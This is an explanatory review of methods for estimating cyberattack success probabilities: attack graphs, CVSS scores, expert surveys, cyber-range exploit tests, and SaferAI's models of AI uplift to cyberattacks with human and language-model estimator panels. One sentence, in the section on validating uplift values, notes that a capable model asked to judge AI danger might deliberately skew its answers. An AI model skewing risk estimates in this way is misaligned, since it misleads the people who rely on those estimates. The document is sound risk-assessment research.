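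## Attack-success probabilities for computer networks, tested in cyber ranges

People who break into computer networks also choose where to strike, and they often need several steps to get what they want. An attacker might take over a web server, use it to reach an office computer, and find a password there that opens the customer database. An attack graph maps such sequences. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (2004), each box in the graph is one action by the intruder, and a path from top to bottom is a complete attack. Software can draw the graph from a list of machines, the connections that the firewalls allow, and the known flaws that a vulnerability scanner finds on the machines.

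In one test, the software found 495,360 paths through the networks of eight small made-up organisations. To decide what to fix, a network's owner needs to know which paths are likely to work, so each step in the graph needs a probability of success.

### Chaining the steps

Suppose an attacker has a 0.4 chance of taking over the web server. From there, two different methods could open the database, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance of reaching the database is

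0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.26.

An analyst who treated the two paths as independent, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.12, would get 1 − 0.8 × 0.88 ≈ 0.30. That is too high because both paths need the same first step.

Errors multiply along an attack path. If three steps each have a true success probability of 0.2 and the analyst enters 0.4 for each, the estimated probability of completing the path is eight times too high.

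Differences in skill between attackers also matter. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each step 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Multiplying the average of 50% over three steps gives 12.5%. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%, about twice as high, because the attackers who get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones. Two safety channels with a shared cause of failure present the same problem, and here the shared cause is the attacker's skill.

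### Borrowing a severity score

Few analysts have measured probabilities for these steps, but almost every published flaw has a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, owns the system. As Holm and Rodhe write in *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, many researchers convert the score into a probability for their models. The simplest conversion is to divide by ten.

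In version 3.1, an analyst chooses a category for each of eight properties of the flaw, and most categories have a numerical weight. Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the internet, easily, without an account and without a user's help. The four weights for these properties give

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89.

If the attack also causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each of these has a weight of 0.56, and

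impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87.

The sum is 9.76, which the system rounds up to 9.8. Changing only the attack complexity from low to high replaces 0.77 with 0.44, which lowers the exploitability to 2.22 and the score to 8.1.

Dividing by ten turns these scores into success rates of 98% and 81%. FIRST defines an attack as low complexity if the attacker can expect "repeatable success", and as high complexity if it can't succeed at will and takes some preparation or effort. An attack that worked once in 50 tries could count as high complexity, and dividing its score by ten would still put its success rate at 81%.

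Including impact in the score causes a worse error. If the first flaw leaked only a little data and did no other harm, its score would be 5.3, and the shortcut would lower the probability from 98% to 53% even though the attack would be just as easy.

FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Holm and Rodhe cite two studies that support this warning. In one, Allodi and Massacci checked which flaws appeared in Symantec's records of attacks. Fixing flaws in order of their CVSS score reduced the risk by about 4%, no better than picking flaws at random, while fixing those that criminals' ready-made attack kits could exploit reduced it by up to 80%. In the other, which covered 34 break-ins during an international exercise, measures based on CVSS did not correlate strongly with the time the attackers needed.

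### Who chose the weights, and who applies them

A committee of FIRST's members set the weights, and *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how. The members first sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity and chose a range of scores for each level. They then built an equation that put most of the flaws in the right range. There are 2,592 possible combinations of categories, and the members checked the equation's scores for some of those they hadn't sorted. The equation missed some of the ranges by up to half a point. The committee never published its data, so nobody can repeat the exercise.

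Mell and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST and elsewhere, tested the equation with a method others can repeat. Twelve committee members compared 66 combinations that cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. The researchers merged the answers by a voting procedure. They then looked for scores that were consistent with the merged answers and as close as possible to the official scores. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

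The equation therefore summarises its maintainers' opinions well. Mell and colleagues conclude that security staff can use it without understanding its inner workings. That is reasonable for severity, which is partly a matter of opinion. However, the study does not support treating the scores as probabilities, because it compared the committee's opinions with an equation the committee had designed to reproduce them. CVSS version 4.0 also relies on judgement. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), experts ranked 270 groups of similar combinations by comparing them.

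People who apply the system also disagree about the categories. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw and found that they rated certain properties inconsistently. A panel can average out disagreement between people, but in a follow-up with 59 of the participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. In the worked example, changing only the judgment of attack complexity can move a score by 1.7 points.

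### CySeMoL's tables

Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm, researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, presented the Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL) in 2013. The user describes an organisation's machines, connections and defences. For each attack step, the tool has a table with a probability of success for every combination of relevant defences. It uses these tables to calculate how likely an attacker is to reach each part of the network. According to KTH, a later version covers 59 types of attack and 58 types of defence.

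Logical rules make up 82% of the table entries. For example, an attacker can't exploit a program without first being able to connect to it. These entries are 0 or 1 and need no data. But they only determine which attacks are possible, so any answer from the tool between 0 and 1 depends on the other 18%.

Most of those remaining entries come from five surveys of experts, with between 4 and 165 respondents each. In four of the surveys, the developers weighted the experts by Cooke's method. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) reports one of these surveys, which covers attacks where someone remotely runs their own code on another person's machine. Depending on the defences, the combined estimates of success ranged from 15% to 67% for attacks on servers and from 43% to 67% for attacks on users' own computers.

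The tool also needs a default assumption for defences that the user knows nothing about. According to *A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014), earlier versions assumed that such a defence was present, and the new version assumes a 50% chance that it is. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time against the defence and 60% of the time without it, this change doubles the calculated probability of success from 20% to 40%, even though the network and the experts' figures are the same.

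### Passing for an expert

CySeMoL's developers checked the whole tool with what they called a Turing test. Five security experts, three novices and the tool each assessed the same systems, and two evaluators rated the answers. The tool's mean score was 2.8, and the experts' mean scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.3.

The tool did about as well as a typical expert, which is useful if an organisation would otherwise have to hire one. The test can also expose absurd results, such as a prediction that removing a firewall makes a network safer.

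But the evaluators had no record of real attacks to check the answers against, so they could only rate how reasonable the answers seemed. If security experts generally overestimate how well a certain defence works, the experts surveyed will have built that error into the tool, the experts in the test will make the same error, and the evaluators will find it reasonable. A more accurate answer might even have scored lower. The experts' own scores also differed, with one getting 1.8 and another 3.3, so a tool that resembles an expert could still be very wrong.

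*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a thesis on a successor, P²CySeMoL, modelled an industrial control system and then used another Turing test. It did not compare the tool's results with attacks either.

### Fifteen experts before an exercise

The same Swedish group had already asked experts for probabilities that it could compare with attacks. In *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues surveyed 15 participants before a cyber defence exercise called Baltic Cyber Shield, in which 16 attackers would face six teams of defenders on a network that imitated critical infrastructure. The participants knew the network, so the survey could leave most conditions unstated. It varied only whether the attacker had a user's access to the targeted program, how severe the flaw was, and whether the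 machine had non-executable memory, which stops the computer from running code in areas meant for data.

The average estimates ranged from 43% to 86%. The participants agreed fairly well about the easiest attack, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. For attackers without access, the standard deviation was between 22 and 30 points, so it would not have been unusual for two participants' estimates to differ by 50 points.

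In three of the four comparisons involving non-executable memory, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a successful attack was slightly higher with the protection than without it. These differences could easily be due to chance, but in a model that copied the averages, the protection would slightly help the attacker.

In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues compared the experts' estimates with attacks during the exercise and called the experts' advice "fairly inaccurate" in general at this level of detail. Weighting the experts by their expertise would probably give a better model, which is consistent with the Delft results. Three respondents rated their own expertise as very high, and one claimed to have none.

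### Two days of attacks on 199 machines

An exercise with defenders is a messy experiment because the defenders change the network during the attack. A cyber range, an isolated network for staging and recording attacks, gives researchers more control. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) used one in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* to test MulVAL, a well-known open-source tool that draws attack graphs.

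The researchers set up eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines. Scripts simulated office workers, following patterns taken from 17 real users, except that the scripts opened every attachment and clicked every link. Two teams of security specialists then spent 48 hours looking for secret keys hidden in the networks, using only public tools. They made 134 attempts to break into machines and took full control of 40.

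MulVAL used the networks' settings and the results of a vulnerability scan to classify each machine by whether an attacker could take it over completely. It did not calculate probabilities here.

| MulVAL's forecast | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The machines that MulVAL predicted to be safe were compromised more than three times as often as the others. MulVAL was right about 91 of the 199 machines, or 46%, whereas calling every machine safe would have been right about 80% of them.

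MulVAL was wrong about the 34 break-ins it classified as impossible. It may still have been right about the 74 machines it classified as vulnerable that nobody took over, because the teams had two days and may have had more promising attacks to try.

The scanner had missed the flaws that the attackers used in all 34 of these break-ins. Sommestad and Sandström added the flaws by hand, but MulVAL still got 27 of the 34 wrong because it treated a remote attack as giving the intruder only an ordinary user's rights, when these flaws gave full control. Correcting that as well brought all 40 break-ins into the graph, or 39 according to the paper's conclusion. The researchers already knew which flaws to add when they made these corrections. When they instead accepted any level of access as a correct forecast, the graph also included the great majority of the machines that had survived.

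These results are less solid than a sample of 199 machines might suggest. One Windows flaw from 2008, which the scanner missed, accounted for 24 of the 40 break-ins. If the scanner had detected it, the results could have been very different. Some machines had also gone without updates for a decade, and the test had users click on everything, which real office workers don't do. Sommestad and Sandström reply that old, well-known flaws should have made the forecasts easier, which seems right.

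CySeMoL wasn't part of the test. A tool with probabilities could rank the half-million paths, and the paper suggests doing this with estimates like those in Sommestad's own survey. But better probabilities wouldn't have helped with the 34 machines, because a path that starts with an unreported flaw isn't in the graph. This is the same failure as the missing branches in the fault tree for a car that won't start.

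### Why 98.2% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds

Holm and Rodhe, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, replaced the human attackers with software, which allowed far more attempts. In a study published in 2020, they scanned 1,179 machines in the agency's cyber range and matched the reported flaws with exploits from a popular public collection. For each attempt, the software restored the machine to a saved state, checked that it could reach the machine, launched the exploit and recorded the result. If an attack needed a victim to open a file or visit a web page, a script did so. Of 5,839 attempts, 185 (3.2%) succeeded.

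They then trained a program to predict the result from the properties of the machine, the software, the flaw and the exploit. After merging repeated attempts with different settings, they had 4,945 cases. The best version was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On cases left out of its training, it had an average accuracy of 98.2% and an F1 score of 0.73.

The two figures differ so much because successful attacks were rare. Holm and Rodhe give averages instead of counts, but working back from them gives roughly this result:

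| | Attack worked | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicted success | 125 | 32 |
| Program predicted failure | 57 | 4,731 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right, (125 + 4,731)/4,945 = 98.2%. A program that always predicted failure would be right in 4,763 cases, or 96.3%, without having learned anything. The F1 score leaves out the 4,731 easy cases:

F1 = 2 × 125 / (2 × 125 + 32 + 57) ≈ 0.74.

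The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a program that always predicts failure. So the program learned something useful, but it missed 31% of the attacks that worked, which are the ones a network's owner most needs to know about.

The program might do worse on new exploits. Holm and Rodhe divided the cases into five parts and tested on each in turn, so the program could have been trained on an exploit and then tested on the same one against another machine. The two most informative properties were the number of lines of code in the exploit and the number of system versions it supports. With only 194 exploits in the study, a line count can come close to identifying one. A harder test would leave every case involving certain exploits out of the training data and then test the program on those cases.

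Accuracy and F1 depend only on whether each predicted probability falls on the correct side of a threshold, so they don't show whether the probabilities are right. If a random forest gives an attack a 30% chance of success, an analyst would want to know that about three in ten such attacks succeed before using the number in an attack graph.

The study also includes a small comparison between judgement and measurement. The developers had ranked each exploit's reliability by hand, and 17 other properties turned out to be more informative than any single rank. This somewhat understates the ranking's importance, because the program treated each rank as a separate property and so divided that importance among several entries. The ranks did come out in the expected order.

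### The same network with different attackers

Staged attacks succeeded far less often than the experts in the CySeMoL survey expected. *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reports an earlier test in which software attacked servers with ready-made exploits. Eight of the 1,223 attempts (0.7%) succeeded, while the experts had estimated 15% to 67%.

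The survey and the test measured different things under the same name, so the difference in their results doesn't show that the experts were wrong by a factor of 20 or more. A skilled attacker studies the target and adjusts the exploit to fit, while the software left most of the settings unchanged. Holm and Sommestad conclude that attacks on servers are still too difficult for novices who can't make such adjustments. Some of the attempts probably also failed because the scanner had reported flaws that weren't there.

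In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran newer tools, which plan and carry out whole attacks without a person, for a total of 1,700 hours in a cyber range. On average, a tool called Lore compromised 97% of the machines, Caldera compromised 7%, and Infection Monkey compromised none. Lore comes from the same agency as the study, so it may have suited the agency's range. Even so, the machines and their flaws can't explain a difference between 0% and 97%. A coefficient for "the chance that an attack succeeds" therefore means little unless the analyst also states who is attacking, with what tools and for how long.

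### What the tests cost

Surveys became popular in this field because they take less effort than experiments. Holm and colleagues explain that an experiment would need many security specialists in a large number of scenarios, whereas the 15 participants in the exercise only had to fill in a questionnaire about eight scenarios.

Tests with human attackers mainly take up people's time. The two teams in the MulVAL test together made fewer than three break-in attempts an hour. The software in the 2020 study made about 30 an hour and finished in eight days, but it ran on a range with about 500 physical servers and machines that various staff had set up over more than a decade. Holm and Rodhe also mention extensive manual work to script the victims' behaviour for each kind of exploit. Once a range and its scripts exist, another thousand attempts cost very little, but an organisation without them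 would find even the first attempt expensive.

The 5,839 attempts average only 30 for each of the 194 exploits, and 157 of the exploits never worked. After 30 failures in 30 attempts, the bound from the first section still allows a success rate of up to about 10%. The true limit is probably higher, because many of the machines resemble one another, so the attempts aren't fully independent.

### How quickly the numbers age

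An attack's success rate can change on the day someone publishes an exploit or a patch, whereas a pump's failure rate may hold for decades. In the Swedish tests, the success rates depend heavily on how many machines in the range still had one Windows flaw from 2008. That flaw let the human teams into 24 machines in 2012, and it accounted for all eight successes in the test of 1,223 attempts and 40 of the 185 successes in the 2020 study.

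Another Windows flaw, which Microsoft announced in 2017, accounted for 33 of the 88 successful attacks on servers in the 2020 study. Patching both flaws on every machine would have cut the total to 15, a reduction of 83%. Experts making estimates a few years earlier could not have allowed for the 2017 flaw, because nobody had announced it yet.

The benefit of one defence can also depend on which others are present. Holm and colleagues suspect that their experts saw little benefit in non-executable memory because the exercise network lacked a second protection that randomises the layout of a program's memory. Non-executable memory may matter a great deal on a system that has both. A survey answer about one defence can therefore become wrong when a software company turns on another by default.

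CySeMoL's surveys date from 2013 or earlier, and KTH now lists the tool among its old projects. Its logical rules may still be sound, but anyone using its probabilities today would have to ask the experts again, especially now that attackers can use AI. A cyber range is quicker to update, because its owner can add the latest exploits and repeat the same attempts within days. The machines need updating too, or the new results will again reflect flaws from 2008 more than the security of a well-maintained network.

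## AI-enabled cyberattack: human panels and language-model panels

The experts behind CySeMoL estimated how often attacks succeed before attackers had AI to help them. To update such figures, an analyst needs the uplift, the change in a risk factor caused by an attacker's access to AI. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine risk models built on uplift estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

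### Four factors and a benchmark score

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

In one scenario, criminal groups break into small firms, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. It starts with 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year. If 5% of these 2,000 attempts succeeded and each success cost $500,000, the annual damage would be $50 million. If AI then raised each of the four factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high.

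SaferAI took the starting values from incident reports, security companies' statistics and case studies, and had an expert review each model. The data are poor because attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes.

The probability of success is also a product. SaferAI divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumes that the attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimate each step's probability of success, assuming the previous step succeeded. In principle, this accounts for differences in attackers' skill, but experts have to adjust for those differences in their heads. In the previous section's example of skilled and unskilled attackers, an expert would have to answer 50%, 68% and 76% for the three steps to get the correct overall probability of 26%.

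Two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, connect the factors to AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies paid rewards. For each factor, experts see five tasks of increasing difficulty from one benchmark. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI can solve more than nine times in ten, and estimate the factor for attackers who have that AI. The answers form a curve, so when a new AI comes out, an analyst can look up its score on the curve without consulting the experts again.

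Neither benchmark tests how well an AI deceives people. The uplift for phishing by amateurs, the largest among the nine scenarios at the AI capabilities of 2025, therefore depends on a guess about how well an AI that solves hacking puzzles would write deceptive emails. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a suitable benchmark.

### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only the scenario about small firms. Every expert had to make 50 estimates, for ten factors with five tasks each. Each estimate needed a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence in that range and a written reason. The experts did this twice, following the IDEA procedure, with an online discussion between the rounds.

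The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability of 50% can at most double, while the number of groups has no fixed limit.

The disagreement still strongly affects the result. When SaferAI propagated the experts' estimates through the model, the mean damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values. As with the steam explosions in NUREG-1150, a few very high estimates largely determine the mean.

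Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. It measures whether experts took account of disagreement, but all nine could agree and still be wrong. The paper reports no scores on questions with known answers, which the Delft studies used to test their panels.

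Some answers look like slips. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its starting value, apparently without taking that value into account. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI.

### Three false numbers

SaferAI also tested one of the reviewers who check its starting values. The team gave him a scenario with 12 probabilities. It had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

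| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "A little high, too" |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

He challenged all three, each time in the right direction. The paper concludes that the review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. The test suggests that this reviewer doesn't simply approve whatever he receives. But with only three trials, the 95% lower limit on the share of such errors he would catch is 37%. The team had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, which reviewers don't normally expect.

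The paper doesn't give his comments on the nine genuine values, so readers can't tell how selective he was. Challenging three of the 12 values at random would catch all three false values once in 220 tries, while challenging nine at random would catch them 38% of the time.

Even a much larger test of this kind would measure only whether reviewers agree with SaferAI. The original values were estimates too, and the team warned in its notes on all three that the source material is weak. The reviewer may also have anchored on the numbers he saw. He suggested 60% after seeing 85%, and might have suggested something lower if he had seen 50%.

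### Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a panel

The human panel took so much work that SaferAI used LLM estimators for the other eight scenarios. It prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts, each with a detailed background. The model first analysed what an AI capable of solving the benchmark task could do, then estimated the factor and gave a range. One human expert checked all the resulting uplift values for implausible ones.

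SaferAI also ran the estimators on the scenario the human panel had judged. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the total damage would be lower by a factor of 37, even with the same probability of success. In the actual comparison, the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the estimators'.

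The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the people did, and their uncertainty about the total was narrower, especially for the most capable AI. They were also sometimes inconsistent, giving the more capable AI a lower uplift even though they had been told in the prompt that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones.

Narrow ranges can even make AI appear to reduce risk. For a quantity, SaferAI's method calculates the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

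mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose that without AI, the most likely damage is $1 million, the range is $0.5 million to $13.5 million, and the mean is $3 million. To account for AI, an estimator raises the most likely value to $1.5 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2.5 million. The mean falls to $1.5 million, although the estimator thought AI would increase the damage.

Something similar affected the published results. With AI at its 2025 capabilities, the calculated risk fell in two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the estimators' narrow ranges and partly to the estimators' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

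### Language models with known answers

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested LLM estimators against answers that can be checked. Their panel has five personas played by a language model, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. Each persona gives an estimate with reasons, another copy of the model summarises the answers without naming anyone, and the personas then revise their estimates. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

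Lorenz and Fritz took the known answers from AI systems' scores on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software flaws for which an AI must write working attacks. They hid one score at a time, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the AI systems, and asked it to estimate the missing score. They ran only one round, so they didn't test whether the feedback and revision help.

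| Benchmark | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Opus 4.1 | Average error, GPT-5.1 | Average error, Opus 4.1 | Error from guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 points | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 points | 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

Two of the three models with openly available weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. The third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

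The panels' success doesn't seem to come from memorised scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing any other scores, the average error rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. But the panels had to be told which AI system they were judging. When the names of the systems and the benchmark were removed, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the remaining scores would give a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average. Cooke complained of a similar bias when critics left out one calibration question at a time.

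The stated ranges were much worse than the best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The prompts asked for plausible ranges without specifying a confidence level, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated intervals. An analyst who entered them in a risk model as 90% ranges would understate the uncertainty.

Using several personas doesn't solve this. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. The same persona on different language models differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Five personas on one language model are therefore much closer to one expert answering five times than to five independent experts. Comparing different language models gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

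### From benchmark scores to real attacks

Estimating a missing benchmark score is much easier than estimating the success of an attack, because the panel can see how similar AI systems did on the same test, while nobody has a comparable table of success rates for real ransomware groups. One persona, for example, placed OpenAI's older GPT-4o between o3-mini, which scored 22.5%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 60%, and estimated about 30%. This is a sensible method, though the true score was 12.5%.

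The correlation of 0.97 on BountyBench also reflects how easy it is to distinguish between kinds of task. The benchmark scores finding, exploiting and repairing flaws separately, and AI systems are usually much better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Predicting that every AI system will get the average score for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

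Risk estimates for future AI also require extrapolation, and the panels made their largest error on CyberGym when they had to extrapolate to a hidden score higher than any they could see.

Lorenz and Fritz then gave SaferAI's ransomware questions to the two language models. The panels mostly tracked the human medians for probabilities, but not for quantities. At the highest level of AI, the final medians were:

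| | Start | People | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The last row multiplies the medians. Switching from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 raises the number of attempts 19-fold, without counting any difference in success or damage. SaferAI had found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimators gave lower quantities than people, but Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones. An analyst therefore can't assume that language models generally estimate too low and correct for it. The written reasons don't show which panel is right, because both panels mentioned the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, and disagreed only about how much they matter.

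Agreement with a human panel would be weak evidence of a model's accuracy in any case, because human panels can disagree with each other. In an earlier SaferAI study on malware development, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of the first panel, so it must have differed from the second by at least 11.6 points on average.

The same pattern appeared outside cybersecurity. Lorenz and Fritz used two language models to repeat a 2019 study in which 22 experts judged how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave about 65 mm, while the human median was 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

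### An ambiguous ransom question

One disagreement came from the question itself. SaferAI's worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The task was to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five personas on each language model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000.

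Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to make clear that it meant the ransom when a victim pays, and all ten personas then started within 6% of $550,000. With the original wording, the feedback round had made the problem worse. The one Opus 4.1 persona that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after being told that it was an outlier.

Lorenz and Fritz treat $550,000 as the intended value, but the language models' answers were closer to the question's literal wording. The right value depends on whether the risk model applies the 30% somewhere else. If it does, starting from $165,000 counts the 30% twice, and if it doesn't, $550,000 makes the ransom losses more than three times too high. The human panel alone wouldn't have revealed the ambiguity, because its members mostly read the question the same way.

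Finding such mistakes may be the best current use for LLM estimators. Repeating the ransomware study cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, and each run took about 11 minutes. A human panel needs up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. An organiser could first test the questions on several language models, fix any that the models interpret differently, and give the human experts only the final version.

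### What would validate an uplift value?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. The report says that benchmarks are most useful for showing that an ability exists and provide little information about how likely or harmful its use would be. It also warns that using language models to judge the danger of language models is circular. The models may share a bias about their own abilities, and a sufficiently capable one might deliberately skew its answers.

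Nobody can check a whole model of AI-enabled catastrophe against past catastrophes. The report therefore recommends partial validation, which means testing individual parts of the model. For an uplift value, the most direct test is a randomised trial in which only some people get help from AI and everything else stays the same. The analyst would record the predicted uplift before the trial and compare it with the result.

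Such a trial could test the probability of success at a single attack step. Volunteers of similar skill could try to run malicious code on the machines in a cyber range, half of them with AI. SaferAI originally estimated a 50% chance of success at this step without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, the researchers would need about 390 independent attempts in each group. A rise that small would still matter if it occurred throughout the attack, because over six steps it would triple the overall probability of success.

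Researchers need field records, such as security companies' counts of active groups and attacks, to measure how many more criminals take up ransomware because AI makes it easier, since no trial can measure this. One of SaferAI's models predicts that attacks per group will increase substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to notice an increase that large. If they see no increase, that would be evidence against the model. AI might not be the cause of an increase, though, because defences, ransom payments and policing change at the same time.

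Records from before attackers used AI are also becoming less useful as a comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find, so trials may eventually be the only way to learn what unaided attackers can do. But researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers and have them attack a real government, so some of the most serious scenarios will remain impossible to test.

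### A trial with 153 novices

The best example of what it takes to measure uplift comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and often had ten participants or fewer. The researchers registered their plans in advance, fixed the statistical analysis before learning who had used AI, and had independent judges assess the work. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

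That result is valuable because the same kind of AI does very well on written biology tests, and an expert who looked only at those scores might have predicted a large uplift. But it doesn't show that the uplift was zero. If half the participants could do the task without AI, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 72%, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement.

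Computer-based trials don't need a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a second 2026 study, compared experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI models alone. Comparing all four groups lets researchers see whether people use an AI's answers well or do worse than the AI alone. But answering questions on a screen doesn't test whether someone can do the work by hand, which was the purpose of the laboratory trial.

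Each trial also covers only certain AI models and certain people. The laboratory result is for novices using AI from mid-2025, so it can't provide an uplift value for trained biologists or for newer models.

### How quickly the estimates age

SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025 and set the "state of the art" on Cybench at 55% of tasks solved, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure was far out of date by 22 March 2026, when the benchmark's website listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 93%, close to the level SaferAI had called "saturated". By then, Opus 4.6 had also reached 66.6% on CyberGym, where Opus 4.1 scored 25%.

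The curve from benchmark scores to risk factors was meant to handle this. The experts had already judged more capable AI, so an analyst can move along the curve without another panel, but only as far as the hardest task. An AI that can solve all 40 puzzles gets the same score as one that can do far more. Under SaferAI's own rules, the best AI should score well below the maximum on a benchmark, and Cybench no longer qualifies. A harder benchmark would need a new set of estimates.

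The choice of score matters too. For BountyBench, SaferAI took 12.5% as the state of the art, the best result for finding flaws. The best result for exploiting a known flaw on the same benchmark was 67.5%, with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lower score suits an attacker who has to discover a new flaw, but the higher one is more relevant to one who uses published flaws that victims haven't fixed.

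The other inputs go out of date even if the AI stays the same. Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both encrypting and stealing data, increasingly only steals it. A model that requires successful encryption would count a theft-only attack as a failure, even if the victim paid. SaferAI also left out new defences, assuming that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders.

Workshop participants generally favoured updating a risk model when its evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI, a new kind of attack or a trial result could each prompt an update. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions and evidence behind each number so that analysts can tell which numbers a new development affects. In the ransomware model, Cl0p's change of method would affect the encryption step and the damage per attack, but the estimate for getting into the network could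 stay the same.

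## Deciding which numbers are worth checking

A trial of one step in SaferAI's ransomware model would need about 780 attempts to break into a machine, and the model has many steps. Analysts can't test every number on that scale, so they have to choose which ones to check. Many numbers aren't worth checking because the decision would be the same whatever the result.

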